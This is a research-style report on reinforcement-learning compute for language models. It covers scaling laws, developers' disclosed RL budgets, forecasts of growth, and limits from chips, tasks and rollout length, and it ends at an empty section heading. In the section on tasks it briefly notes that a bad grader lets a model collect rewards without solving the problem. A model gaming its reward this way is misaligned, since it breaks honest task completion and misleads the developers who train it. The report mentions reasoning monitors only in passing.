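Researchers have made quantitative forecasts of pretraining for years, and much of the work on RL is an attempt to do the same. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that a language model's loss falls as a power law in model size, amount of data and compute. For compute the law is L = a·C⁻ᵇ, where L is the loss, C is the compute, and a and b are constants fitted to the results. In *RL Scaling Laws for LLMs*, Wolfe explains that researchers usually measure the loss on held-out text, count compute as 6 × parameters × tokens, and plot both on logarithmic scales, where a power law becomes a straight line. If b were 0.05, for example, every tenfold increase in compute would cut the loss by about 11%. A developer can fit the line to small runs and extend it to predict the loss of a large one.

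A given compute budget can go to a larger model or to more text, and the line for compute alone does not show which split is best. Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind studied this in 2022 with equal-compute sweeps. In each sweep, researchers train models of several sizes, each on as many tokens as a fixed budget allows. A budget of 1.8e24 FLOP, for example, is enough to train a model with 15 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens, 30 billion on 10 trillion, or 60 billion on 5 trillion. A model that is too small cannot make full use of the text, and one that is too large is trained on too little of it, so the loss follows a U-shaped curve with its minimum at the best size. Repeating the sweep at several budgets shows how the best size grows with compute, and a second power law extends that trend to larger budgets.

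Early studies disagreed on how to divide compute between model size and data. As Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) recount in *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, Kaplan and colleagues advised increasing model size faster than data, while Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that the two should grow at the same rate. Under the later rule, 100 times the compute calls for about ten times the parameters and ten times the tokens. Shen and colleagues ran the same kind of study on small language models trained on records of chess games, using 11 compute budgets and 10 model sizes. The model size with the lowest loss was also close to the best size for solving chess puzzles, which is some evidence that a scaling law for loss can also apply to skill.

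Extrapolation of this kind depends on a smooth measure of performance. Pretraining loss improves by small, regular amounts over several orders of magnitude. RL researchers usually track the pass rate, the share of rollouts that succeed. It cannot go above 1, so it cannot keep rising in a straight line, and Khatri and colleagues fit an S-shaped curve instead. Average reward can be even harder to extrapolate. Zheng and colleagues trained agents in two game-like environments and found that average reward did not extrapolate well to larger runs, but an Elo score, a rating used in chess, did. They computed it by comparing agents on the same set of levels.

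Pretraining forecasts also depend on a fixed source of data. Different models can be pretrained on the same corpus, but in RL the model generates its own training data, which change as it improves. Developers also change the tasks. Reflection AI changed its task mixture five times during the run and added a harder set of software problems 83% of the way through. A curve fitted to the scores from such a run reflects these task changes as well as the added compute.

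The remaining condition is a settled recipe. Khatri and colleagues think that pretraining has converged on recipes that scale predictably, while RL has no clear standard. A curve fitted to one RL method describes only that method, and another method that does worse in small runs may do better in large ones. These are good reasons to test an RL scaling law before relying on it, but they do not prove that no such law exists.

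### Spending and returns

A forecast about RL compute can predict how many FLOP developers will use for RL by some date, or how much a given increase in RL compute will improve a model. People often conflate the two, though the evidence for each is quite different.

Evidence about how much compute developers will use for RL comes from what they disclose about their runs, the trend across those disclosures, and the limits on how long that trend can last. Epoch AI argues, for example, that if RL compute grows tenfold every few months, it will soon match the largest training runs. After that, it can grow only as fast as training compute as a whole, which was growing roughly fourfold a year as of 2025. This argument does not depend on how much RL improves models.

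Evidence on returns to RL compute comes from developers' charts of scores against compute, from controlled experiments that vary one thing at a time, and from theory about how much a model can learn from a pass-or-fail reward, which carries at most one bit per rollout. This evidence alone can't predict how much developers will choose to spend, although a developer who expects poor returns has less reason to pay for a larger run.

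Predicting capability requires forecasting both how fast RL compute will grow and how much performance improves with compute. For example, if a benchmark score rose by 10 points for each tenfold increase in RL compute, fourfold growth in a year would add about 6 points and tenfold growth would add 10. If the score rose by only 3 points per tenfold increase, even tenfold growth would add less than fourfold growth does in the first case.

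Errors in counting compute also affect the estimated level of RL compute and the slope differently. If a forecaster has the utilisation wrong by a factor of three, the estimated RL compute is wrong by the same factor, which could move the date at which RL matches pretraining by about a year at fourfold annual growth. The same error in every run leaves the slope unchanged, because the slope comes from ratios between runs. If utilisation differs from run to run, for instance because later runs have longer rollouts, the error does not cancel and the slope is wrong too.

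## What developers have disclosed about RL compute

Developers have published few figures for RL compute. The figures use different units, and it is often unclear which stages of training they cover. Outside analysts have estimated some of the missing figures from GPU-hours, token counts or charts. Most sources compare RL with pretraining alone, so the percentages below are RL compute divided by pretraining compute unless described as a share of the total.

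### The first reasoning models

OpenAI released its reasoning model o3 four months after o1. When it announced o3, it showed a chart of both models' scores on AIME, a mathematics competition, against training compute. The final o3 used ten times as much compute as the final o1, but the presenters did not say what kind of compute this was. Epoch AI thinks it was almost certainly RL compute. The earliest version of o1 on the chart used about a ten-thousandth of o3's compute and still scored around 25%, which would be very unlikely if the chart included pretraining compute.

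In *RL Environments and RL for Science*, another SemiAnalysis report, Kourabi and Patel (2026) write that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o. If so, o1 and o3 had the same pretraining, and any difference in compute came from later stages. The chart still gives only a ratio, not the size of either run.

In January 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that every developer was still spending little on RL, that spending $1 million instead of $0.1 million was enough for huge gains, and that companies were working to increase their spending to hundreds of millions or billions of dollars. It is unclear whether the $0.1 million and $1 million figures describe real models. Epoch AI infers that Amodei thought RL runs up to then had used well below 1e26 FLOP.

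Nvidia and Microsoft disclosed more about their own reasoning models. Nvidia reported that the RL stage for Llama-Nemotron Ultra took 140,000 H100 GPU-hours. If utilisation was 30%, that is about 1.5e23 FLOP, or less than 1% of the 4e25 FLOP Meta used to pretrain the original model, Llama 3.1 405B. Microsoft trained Phi-4-reasoning for 90 RL steps, with 64 problems per step and 8 rollouts per problem. Epoch AI assumed an average rollout length of 10,000 tokens, based on the midpoint of a graph, and estimated that the RL training used about 4e19 FLOP, which is under 0.01% of the model's pretraining compute.

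Nvidia's percentage is low partly because the company started from a very large model. The same 1.5e23 FLOP would be about 5% of the pretraining compute of DeepSeek-V3, the base model for DeepSeek-R1.

Before starting RL, Nvidia also fine-tuned its model on solutions written by DeepSeek-R1, and Microsoft fine-tuned its model on solutions from OpenAI's o3-mini. Both models thus benefited from RL that DeepSeek and OpenAI had done, but Nvidia's and Microsoft's compute figures don't include it. Denain and Wu cite a similar case, disclosed by Anthropic, in which MiniMax extracted over 13 million exchanges from Claude to train its own models. A good benchmark score is therefore weak evidence of how much RL a developer did itself.

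### Re-estimating DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, became a common reference point because it scored about as well as o1 and because DeepSeek described much of the training. But the original paper left out the number of rollouts per step, which led to a large error in the best-known estimate of the model's RL compute.

In *What went into training DeepSeek-R1*, Epoch AI estimated the RL compute from the number of tokens. It inferred about 8,000 steps and an average rollout of 4,000 tokens from the charts in DeepSeek's paper. It took the batch size from DeepSeek's earlier work, which used 1,024 questions with 64 rollouts each. Together these give about 2 trillion tokens. The model has 37 billion active parameters, and Epoch AI assumed 8 FLOP per parameter per token. This matches the 8N rule but is derived differently, with 4 FLOP for generation, because attention takes an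 unusual amount of compute in this model, and 4 for the backward pass. The estimate came to 6.1e23 FLOP, about 20% of pretraining compute. Epoch AI considered the batch size the biggest source of uncertainty and thought the true number of questions might be half as large.

DeepSeek later published the missing numbers in the revised version of *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). Each step used 32 questions with 16 rollouts each, or 512 rollouts. Epoch AI had assumed 128 times as many (65,536). The run lasted 10,400 steps, so with Epoch AI's other assumptions it generated about 21 billion tokens and used about 6e21 FLOP, or 0.2% of pretraining compute. This estimate may be somewhat low, because DeepSeek doubled the maximum rollout length after step 8,200 and the answers became longer. But even if rollouts averaged 20,000 tokens from then on, the total would be about 1.2e22 FLOP.

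The GPU time that DeepSeek reported implies Epoch AI's estimate was more than the hardware could have performed. The run used 101,000 H800 GPU-hours, which could supply at most 3.6e23 FLOP at full 16-bit speed, or about 5.5e23 at the faster 8-bit speed that Epoch AI assumed for pretraining. At the 5–20% utilisation that Denain and Wu assume for RL, the chips would have performed between 2e22 and 7e22 FLOP, or roughly 0.6–2.4% of pretraining.

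The estimate from GPU time is still higher than the one from rollouts. The two would agree if utilisation were about 2–3%, which is below the range in Denain and Wu's main text but within the 1–10% range in their appendix. Comparing GPU-hours is more reliable because it requires no assumption about utilisation. Epoch AI calculates that pretraining took 2.66 million H800-hours, so the RL run took 3.8% as many.

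All these figures are for R1-Zero, an experimental model that DeepSeek trained with RL alone. DeepSeek then trained R1 from the same base model, alternating supervised fine-tuning with two stages of RL. It reports 41,000 H800-hours for R1, without separating RL from supervised fine-tuning, and another 5,000 for creating the fine-tuning data. R1 alone took about 1.5% as many hours as pretraining, and the whole project, including R1-Zero, took 5.5%. The larger figure is arguably the better measure because DeepSeek used some of R1-Zero's outputs to train R1.

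News coverage sometimes mixed up the R1 and R1-Zero runs. CTV News' *China's DeepSeek says its hit AI model cost just US$294,000 to train* describes 80 hours of training on 512 chips. Those 80 hours cover only the R1 run, which cost $82,000 of the $294,000. Most of the rest went to R1-Zero, which ran for 198 hours on the same number of chips.

Epoch AI's cost estimate was much closer than its FLOP estimate. It guessed that all the training that turned V3 into R1 cost about $1 million, about 3.4 times what DeepSeek reported at the same price of $2 per GPU-hour. Epoch AI had assumed that RL would use the chips about as efficiently as pretraining did, and it considered a utilisation of around 5% unrealistic. The run generated far fewer tokens than Epoch AI had assumed and probably used the chips far less efficiently, so the two errors partly cancelled out in the cost estimate.

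The correction also weakens an inference about OpenAI's models. Epoch AI had cited R1 and Llama-Nemotron Ultra as using over 1e23 FLOP of RL, and argued from this that o1 and o3 were probably not many orders of magnitude behind the largest training runs, which exceeded 1e26 FLOP. Both methods now put R1-Zero below 1e23 FLOP, and Llama-Nemotron Ultra would also be below it if its utilisation was under about 20%.

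### Grok 4 and parity with pretraining

xAI's announcement of Grok 4 in July 2025 is an early case of a developer describing its RL as comparable in scale to pretraining. *Grok 4* (2025) describes an RL run "at pretraining scale" on a cluster of 200,000 GPUs, with more than ten times as much compute as before. A chart from the launch appears to show that Grok 4 used the same amount of pretraining compute as Grok 3, and as much compute for RL as for pretraining.

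The chart has no numbers on its compute axis, and it is unclear whether the bars represent FLOP or GPU time. If xAI used equal GPU time for pretraining and RL, but utilisation in RL was a third of that in pretraining, RL would make up half of the GPU time but a quarter of the FLOP.

Accounts also differ on what grew tenfold. The Information's *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning* reports that Grok 4 used ten times as much RL compute as Grok 3. According to R&D World, Musk said that training as a whole grew by an order of magnitude from Grok 2 to Grok 3, and again from Grok 3 to Grok 4. The second increase is hard to reconcile with the chart, because if pretraining stayed the same and RL went from a tenth of it to an equal amount, total compute less than doubled. R&D World also reports that Jimmy Ba, an xAI co-founder, claimed ten times more RL compute than any rival model. Rivals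 had published too little for outsiders to check this.

Estimates of Grok 4's total training compute do not establish how much went to RL. Epoch AI estimates that training used about 5e26 FLOP and took 246 million H100-hours, but warns that both kinds of estimate depend largely on vague public statements by xAI. The two figures are hard to reconcile. At full 16-bit speed, that many hours could supply about 8.8e26 FLOP, so the total implies an average utilisation of 57%. This would be high for pretraining alone, and it is very unlikely if half of the time went to RL. Unless much of the training used 8-bit arithmetic, either the FLOP estimate is too high or the estimate of hours is too low.

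### From GPT-5 to the models of 2026

OpenAI has not published a comparable figure for GPT-5, which came out a month after Grok 4. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) argues that OpenAI concentrated on post-training a smaller model, so GPT-5 probably needed less training compute than GPT-4.5. Post-training covers all training after pretraining, including supervised fine-tuning as well as RL. Epoch AI writes that before the first reasoning models, most developers used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training.

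Epoch AI estimates that RL for GPT-5 used between 10% and 200% as much compute as pretraining, or 9% to 67% of the two combined. It is also unclear what such an estimate should include. Epoch AI asks whether, when a larger model generates training data for a smaller one, the smaller model's training compute should include the compute used to train the larger one.

Some developers appear to have increased RL compute more slowly. Kourabi and Patel estimate that Google's post-training compute for Gemini 2.5 Pro was under 5% of its pretraining compute at launch. They think Google increased it for Gemini 3, but that it remained small compared with that of other leading developers. They put the share for Qwen, Alibaba's family of models, at about 5% as of January 2026. They do not show how they derived these figures, so it is hard to judge how reliable they are.

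DeepSeek reported in late 2025 that its post-training budget for V3.2 exceeded 10% of the pretraining cost. The percentage seems to refer to money or GPU time, not FLOP. If the pretraining cost is the 2.66 million H800-hours used for V3, the post-training budget was more than 266,000 hours, compared with 147,000 for R1 and R1-Zero together. DeepSeek may have included later pretraining in the cost, in which case the budget was larger.

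Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in AI agents, has reported some of the highest ratios. Its *Introducing Composer 1.5* (February 2026) states that Cursor scaled RL 20 times further than for Composer 1, using the same pretrained model, and that post-training used more compute than pretraining the base model. If nearly all of this post-training was RL, RL for Composer 1 must have used more than about 5% as much compute as pretraining.

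Composer 2.5 followed in May 2026. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* names its base model as Kimi K2.5, which the Chinese developer Moonshot AI had trained and released. Cursor reports that 85% of Composer 2.5's compute went into additional training and RL, nearly six times as much as went into the base model. That figure includes continued pretraining, in which Cursor trained the model to predict more text before starting RL. The RL stage also included a method that is not RL in the usual sense. Cursor inserted a hint at the point where a rollout had gone wrong, then trained the model to respond without the hint as it would have with it. Cursor gives no breakdown, so the 85% is only an upper limit on RL's share.

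A company that starts from another company's base model can reach a high RL share without an especially large RL run, because it can put its whole training budget into later stages. The share depends as much on how the base model was pretrained as on the amount of RL. Cursor is now training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, using ten times as much total compute. RL could make up a smaller share of that model's training even if RL compute grows several times over.

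Reflection AI's Beam is a better test in this respect because the company did its own pretraining. RL took more than half of the combined GPU-hours for pretraining and RL, though possibly well under half of the FLOP.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta do not appear to have published RL compute figures for their 2026 models. Z.ai and MiniMax disclosed their spending on research and development compute when they went public. Denain and Wu give the amounts as $216 million for Z.ai and $141 million for MiniMax, each over about a year. These totals do not show how much went to RL.

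| Model | Figure | Unit | Stated by | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 to o3 | 10 times | Training compute, probably RL only | OpenAI | Read off a chart by Epoch AI |
| Llama-Nemotron Ultra | 140,000 | H100-hours of RL | Nvidia | Disclosed |
| Llama-Nemotron Ultra | Under 1% | RL as % of original model's pretraining FLOP | Epoch AI | Estimated from disclosed hours |
| Phi-4-reasoning | Under 0.01% | RL as % of pretraining FLOP | Epoch AI | Estimated from steps and a chart |
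| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 6.1e23 (20% of pretraining) | FLOP | Epoch AI | Estimated; too high |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 101,000 (3.8% of pretraining) | H800-hours | *DeepSeek-R1* | Disclosed; percentage calculated |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 2e22 to 7e22 | FLOP | Calculated here | Disclosed hours at 5–20% utilisation |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 41,000 | H800-hours, fine-tuning not separated | *DeepSeek-R1* | Disclosed |
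| Grok 3 to Grok 4 | Over 10 times | RL compute | xAI | Disclosed |
| Grok 4 | About 100% | RL as % of pretraining; FLOP or GPU time | xAI | Read off a chart |
| GPT-5 | 10–200% | RL as % of pretraining compute | Epoch AI | Estimated |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Under 5% | Post-training as % of pretraining compute | Kourabi and Patel | Estimated |
| Qwen, January 2026 | About 5% | Post-training as % of pretraining compute | Kourabi and Patel | Estimated |
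| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Over 10% | Post-training as % of pretraining cost | DeepSeek | Disclosed |
| Composer 1 to 1.5 | 20 times | RL, unit not given | Cursor | Disclosed |
| Composer 1.5 | Over 100% | Post-training as % of pretraining compute | Cursor | Disclosed |
| Composer 2.5 | 85% | Share of total compute, with continued pretraining | Cursor | Disclosed |
| Beam | Over 50% | Share of GPU-hours for pretraining and RL | Reflection AI | Calculated from disclosed use |

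### Measuring growth from these figures

RL compute has clearly grown a great deal, and errors in the estimates are unlikely to change that. If Grok 4 used 5e26 FLOP in total and a quarter of it went to RL, as in the calculation based on GPU time, its RL run would be more than 1,000 times as large as R1-Zero's, even using the highest estimate for R1-Zero based on its GPU-hours. If the Grok 4 estimate were ten times too high, its run would still be more than 100 times as large. However, the two developers had very different budgets, so this comparison is better evidence of how widely RL runs varied in 2025 than of how fast any one developer increased them.

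OpenAI, xAI and Cursor each reported a tenfold or twentyfold increase in RL compute from one of its models to the next, but none of them disclosed the compute used for either model or when the runs took place. Analysts therefore have to use release dates, which can be months after training ends.

The published increases are probably larger than typical ones. xAI and Cursor announced theirs while promoting new products. A developer that increased RL compute by half, or that got little from a much larger run, has less reason to mention it. Developers can also have reason to publish low figures. DeepSeek had become known for training models cheaply, and its low figures for R1 supported that reputation. The largest developers may have done RL runs much larger than any in the table without disclosing them.

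DeepSeek is the only developer here with disclosed ratios of post-training to pretraining at two different times, and its growth is still hard to measure. R1-Zero used 3.8% as many GPU-hours as pretraining, or 5.5% with R1 included. The post-training budget for V3.2 was over 10% of pretraining cost. If the two measures are comparable, the ratio grew by a factor of at least 1.8 to 2.6 in about a year. A forecaster who started from the earlier estimate of 20% could have concluded that the ratio had fallen by half.

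## Extrapolating the growth of RL compute

In May 2025 Josh You of Epoch AI published a forecast of RL compute growth. It started from the estimate of 6e23 FLOP for DeepSeek-R1's RL training and put the largest training runs above 1e26 FLOP in total. It assumed that RL compute would keep growing tenfold every three to five months, in line with the jump from o1 to o3, while total training compute grew about fourfold a year. RL is part of total training compute, so it cannot grow faster than the total for long. Epoch AI concluded that the two would probably converge "by 2026", and that RL compute growth would then slow to about fourfold a year.

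### When the lines meet

The gap between 6e23 and 1e26 FLOP is a factor of 167, or 2.2 orders of magnitude. The largest runs keep growing while RL catches up. At fourfold a year, they gain 0.05 orders of magnitude a month. If RL grows tenfold every k months, it gains 1/k, so the time to close a gap of g orders of magnitude is

months = g ÷ (1/k − 0.05)

For a gap of 2.2, this gives about 8 months when k is 3, 11 when k is 4 and 15 when k is 5. The table repeats the calculation for lower starting points, including the range that DeepSeek's GPU-hours imply.

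| Starting RL compute (FLOP) | Basis | Months if tenfold every 3 | Every 4 | Every 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6e23 | Epoch AI's estimate for R1 | 8 | 11 | 15 |
| 1.5e23 | Llama-Nemotron Ultra's GPU-hours at 30% utilisation | 10 | 14 | 19 |
| 7e22 | R1-Zero's GPU-hours at 20% utilisation | 11 | 16 | 21 |
| 2e22 | R1-Zero's GPU-hours at 5% utilisation | 13 | 19 | 25 |

The original estimate for R1 was probably 9 to 30 times too high, but with the corrected estimates the lines would meet only 3 to 10 months later. Counting from R1's release in January 2025, they would meet between September 2025 and April 2026 with the original estimate, and between December 2025 and February 2027 with the corrected ones.

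The growth rate matters much more. Tenfold growth every three to five months is 250-fold to 10,000-fold a year, and the only evidence for it was a single pair of models. From the original starting point, the lines would take 19 months to meet if RL compute grew tenfold every six months, and more than five years if it grew tenfold every year.

### What a tenfold increase costs

RL compute could grow this fast at first because it was a small share of total training compute. If RL compute is s times pretraining compute, raising it tenfold while holding pretraining fixed multiplies the total by (1 + 10s) ÷ (1 + s). The total rises 1.09-fold if RL starts at 1% of pretraining compute, 1.8-fold if it starts at 10%, and 5.5-fold if the two start equal.

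The increase is steeper in GPU-hours than in FLOP. If RL runs at a third of pretraining's utilisation, a tenfold increase in RL compute raises total GPU-hours 1.26-fold when RL starts at 1% of pretraining FLOP, and 7.75-fold when it starts equal to pretraining FLOP.

The same pattern holds in dollars. Epoch AI put the cost of DeepSeek-V3's 3e24 FLOP pretraining run at around $6 million. At that price per FLOP, scaling RL from 6e23 to 6e24 FLOP adds about $11 million, which any large developer can afford, while scaling it from 1e26 to 1e27 FLOP adds about $1.8 billion. RL's lower hardware utilisation would raise both figures.

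However, the slowdown could be gradual. Suppose a developer quadruples its total training compute every year, holds pretraining constant and puts the rest into RL. If RL compute starts at 1% of pretraining compute, it can grow about 300-fold in the first year. If it starts equal to pretraining compute, it can grow sevenfold in the first year, 4.4-fold in the second and 4.1-fold in the third. In that case, RL would make up 88% of training compute after one year and 97% after two. These are upper limits, because a developer that also wants a bigger base model has less compute left for RL.

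### How the forecast turned out

The forecast that RL would reach the scale of the largest training runs held up well. In mid-2025 SemiAnalysis still described spending on RL as generally small next to spending on pretraining, but Grok 4, released that July, appears to have used about as much compute for RL as for pretraining. If RL took between a quarter and a half of the 5e26 FLOP that Epoch AI estimates for the whole model, it used 1.3e26 to 2.5e26 FLOP, more than the forecast set for the largest runs.

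Grok 4 came out two months after the forecast and six months after R1, sooner than even the fastest path in the table. The most likely explanation is that R1 was a poor guide to RL compute at the leading American developers, which had far more compute and may already have been doing much larger RL runs. The compute total for Grok 4 is uncertain, so the exact date is not very informative.

Other developers reached parity later or have not clearly reached it. Cursor's post-training compute passed its base model's pretraining compute with Composer 1.5 in February 2026, but this is a weaker test than Grok 4 because the run may still have been far smaller than the world's largest. The estimates for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen were well short of parity, and the range for GPT-5 was too wide to show whether it had reached parity.

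*Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* (Lambert, 2026) reproduces a SemiAnalysis chart estimating how Anthropic and OpenAI together divided their compute between early 2024 and late 2026. Pretraining fell from 67% to 7%, while post-training and RL rose from 5% to 55%. If the chart is right, the two companies now use about eight times as much compute for post-training and RL as for pretraining. The chart covers all of their compute, including experiments, and its later quarters are estimates, so it supports the direction of the forecast but does not give RL's share of any final run.

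Kantrowitz (2026) reports in *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says* that the data company Scale AI said over half of its training work involved RL, up from under a quarter six months earlier. Those figures describe one supplier's mix of work, so they are weak evidence about compute.

The second part of the forecast, that growth in RL compute would slow to about fourfold a year, cannot yet be tested because no developer has published two absolute figures for its RL compute after parity. It is also unclear whether the largest training runs kept to their trend. At fourfold a year from 1e26 FLOP in May 2025, they would reach about 9e26 FLOP by December 2026. Epoch AI estimates the longer trend since 2020 at about fivefold a year, but the largest run it lists is still Grok 4.

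Epoch AI also suggested that progress in reasoning models might slow once growth in RL compute did, but cautioned that better data and algorithms might have caused most of the progress so far. Testing this would require knowing the returns to RL compute, and Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) describes the public data on these returns as thin.

### Chips

After RL reaches parity, a developer that wants much more of it has to buy more chips or take them from other work. The world's supply of chips is growing more slowly than fourfold a year. Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that the computing capacity of the AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Growth may be slowing further, but the signs are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull between generations of Nvidia chips.

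Peak computing speed may be the wrong measure for RL, because memory bandwidth limits generation. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Generating agent rollouts for RL is much like running agents for customers. If the estimate also applies to RL, RL could grow faster than chip supply for a while by using each chip more fully. Utilization could rise a lot if generation now runs at a few percent of peak.

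The leading developers' compute has also grown faster than the world's supply because they have taken a larger share of it. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI quadrupled its computing power in both 2024 and 2025. The developers' share can't keep growing indefinitely. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together had 15–20% of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025. If they started from 20% and quadrupled their compute each year while the world's tripled, they would have about 40% after two and a half years and 80% within five.

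From then on, fourfold growth would require the industry to more than double its capital spending every year, starting from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch AI considers this feasible only if AI dramatically speeds up economic growth. The fourfold rate to which growth in RL compute was expected to slow may therefore last only a few more years.

There was little sign of the limit by late 2026. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* estimates that compute spending is growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

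RL has to compete with paying customers for these chips. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes estimates that the number of tokens the world can serve is growing three- to fourfold a year, while demand is growing about tenfold. Some of the compute that does go to RL runs grader models, and some may be used to monitor the agents' reasoning. According to Lambert, OpenAI's monitoring uses about 20% as much compute as the inference it monitors.

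### Tasks and environments

More chips help only if developers have suitable tasks to train models on. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at AI developers and at startups that build RL environments, the simulated workplaces where a model attempts tasks. Most said a task costs $200 to $2,000. A copy of a simple website cost about $20,000, and a faithful copy of a product like Slack could cost $300,000.

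Barber and Denain also cite an estimate by Mechanize, one of the startups, that developers spend around $2,400 of compute on each task during RL. At that rate, $1 billion of RL compute would use about 420,000 tasks, which would cost between $80 million and $830 million, or 8% to 83% of the compute cost. The actual share seems closer to the low end. Anthropic had reportedly discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in a year, while projections put OpenAI's research and development compute for 2026 at around $19 billion.

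The interviewees found keeping quality up while producing more tasks a bigger problem than money, so money may not be the main constraint. A bad grader lets the model collect rewards without solving the problem, and builders need many rounds of testing to find such loopholes. One founder said the difficulty of producing good tasks was all that kept the company from earning more.

Tasks also become less useful for training as the model improves. One interviewee suggested dropping a task once the model succeeds about 70% of the time. Several wanted a minimum pass rate of 2–3%, or one success in 64 or 128 rollouts. A model with a 2% pass rate has a 28% chance of at least one success in 16 rollouts and a 73% chance in 64. Each hard task therefore uses more compute, so the number of tasks does not have to grow as fast as RL compute, though hard tasks are also the most expensive to write.

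Some skills are difficult to turn into tasks however much a developer spends. *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, an essay from the Dwarkesh Podcast, argues that a domain has to be "grindable" as well as checkable. A developer can give a thousand agents identical copies of a code repository and compare their attempts, but Amazon would block a thousand agents sent through its checkout. Building a company or winning a court case is even harder to turn into a task, since the result may take months or years and nobody can replay the same situation with a different choice.

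This would limit useful RL compute to the domains that developers can simulate, unless skills learned there carry over to other domains, which the essay leaves as an open question. The essay also predicts that models will become good enough at coding to build accurate copies of common software. That would remove much of the obstacle for office work, but none of it for elections or court cases.

### Long rollouts and experiments

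Rollout time sets a different kind of limit, because each update to the model depends on the ones before it. Lambert shows data from a million rollouts in one day of a production run at Microsoft AI. The median rollout took 7 minutes for mathematics and science, 34 minutes for competitive coding and 93 minutes for software engineering, where a rollout typically involved 249 turns.

DeepSeek's R1-Zero run made 10,400 updates in 198 hours, or about one every 70 seconds. If each update had to wait for a 93-minute rollout, the same number would take almost two years. Even 1,000 updates would take 65 days. Overlapping generation and training avoids the wait, but the longer a rollout takes, the more out of date the model version that began it will be when the rollout finishes.

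Long rollouts limit the number of successive updates more than they limit total compute, because a developer can use more compute in the same time by running more rollouts per update. However, long rollouts may make that extra compute less useful.

The largest potential source of extra compute for final training runs inside a company is the compute it uses for experiments. Denain and Wu estimate that final runs take only a small share of research spending, so a developer could in principle double that share without buying more chips. But it could do this only a few times, and it would give up experiments that show which tasks, graders and algorithms work. RL is newer than pretraining and its methods are less settled, so it probably needs more experiments. Epoch AI warned in its forecast that a persistent research overhead of this kind could stop RL from scaling as far as the simple trend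 implies.

### Pope's balancing argument

These limits affect how fast RL can grow but don't show what share of compute a developer should want to give it. Reiner Pope, who runs the chip company MatX, offered a way to estimate this share in an April 2026 lecture on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast. A developer can pretrain a smaller model for longer than would be efficient for pretraining alone. Pretraining then takes more compute to reach a given level of performance, but generating each token later takes less, both in RL and in serving customers.

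Pope's rule of thumb is that when one cost falls as another rises, their sum tends to be smallest where the two are equal. For the curves 1/x and x, the minimum is at x = 1, where both equal 1. For costs A·x⁻ᵃ and B·xᵇ, however, the sum is smallest where a times the first cost equals b times the second, so the two are equal there only if a = b. If a were twice b, the first cost would be half the second at the minimum. Pope acknowledged that a proper answer would require fitting the exponents, but assumed equality instead.

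The rule divides a model's lifetime compute equally among pretraining, RL and serving. Dwarkesh Patel suggested that total training compute might instead equal serving compute, which would give RL a quarter of the total if training compute were split equally between pretraining and RL. Pope accepted this as equally valid and thought the difference was too small to matter.

To convert the equal split into token counts, Pope counted 6N FLOP per pretraining token, 2N to 6N per RL token and 2N per served token for a model with N active parameters. He guessed that chips generating text are about 30% as efficient as chips doing pretraining. With these figures, an equal split means 0.9 served tokens and 0.3 to 0.9 RL tokens for every pretraining token, whatever the value of N. Using the 8N rule for RL would lower the bottom of that range to about 0.2. Given how rough the inputs were, Pope concluded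 that the three token counts should be roughly the same.

Pope then estimated the pretraining data from the number of tokens served. He guessed that a leading model serves about 50 million tokens a second for two months before its successor replaces it, or over 200 trillion tokens in total. Dwarkesh Patel had heard, without a firm source, that pretraining uses 150 trillion. If the model has 100 billion active parameters, which is also a guess, the rule from Hoffmann and colleagues of about 20 tokens per parameter would call for only 2 trillion. Pope concluded that leading models train on about 100 times as much text as that rule recommends.

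The factor of 100 is very uncertain because it depends on guesses about traffic, model size and lifetime. With 150 trillion tokens, those guesses imply 9e25 FLOP of pretraining, less than a fifth of the estimated total for Grok 4. Pope also pointed out that some models turn out worse than their rivals and get little use. A developer that allows for this should expect fewer served tokens and overtrain less.

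The prediction about serving is easier to check. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* had earlier made a similar one. Epoch AI finds that OpenAI split its 2025 compute about evenly between serving and research and development. It puts Anthropic's compute spending that year at $4.1 billion for research and development and $2.7 billion for serving. Training and serving are close to balance at both companies, but only if experiments count as training. If final training runs took around a tenth of research compute in 2025, as they did at OpenAI in 2024, the companies spent far less on them than on serving. Pope's calculation has no term for experiments, so it is unclear whether to test the prediction against all research and development or only final runs.

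The balancing argument and the trend imply the same RL share of training at the point where the lines meet, but different shares after that. Pope's rule keeps RL at half of training cost at any budget, which would be about 23% of training FLOP if RL is 30% as efficient as pretraining. Under the trend, RL's share can keep rising towards 100% as long as developers put new compute into RL and hold pretraining compute constant.

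The evidence from 2026 is mostly above Pope's figure. SemiAnalysis estimates that post-training accounted for 89% of the compute Anthropic and OpenAI used for pretraining and post-training combined. Part of the difference may come from reusing base models. If OpenAI built several models on GPT-4o, as Kourabi and Patel report, it ran pretraining once and RL several times. Pope's rule would then balance that one pretraining run against all the RL runs together. Each RL run could be well under half of its own model's training compute, even if the company used far more compute for RL than for pretraining in a given quarter.

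## Reading the returns to RL compute off published charts

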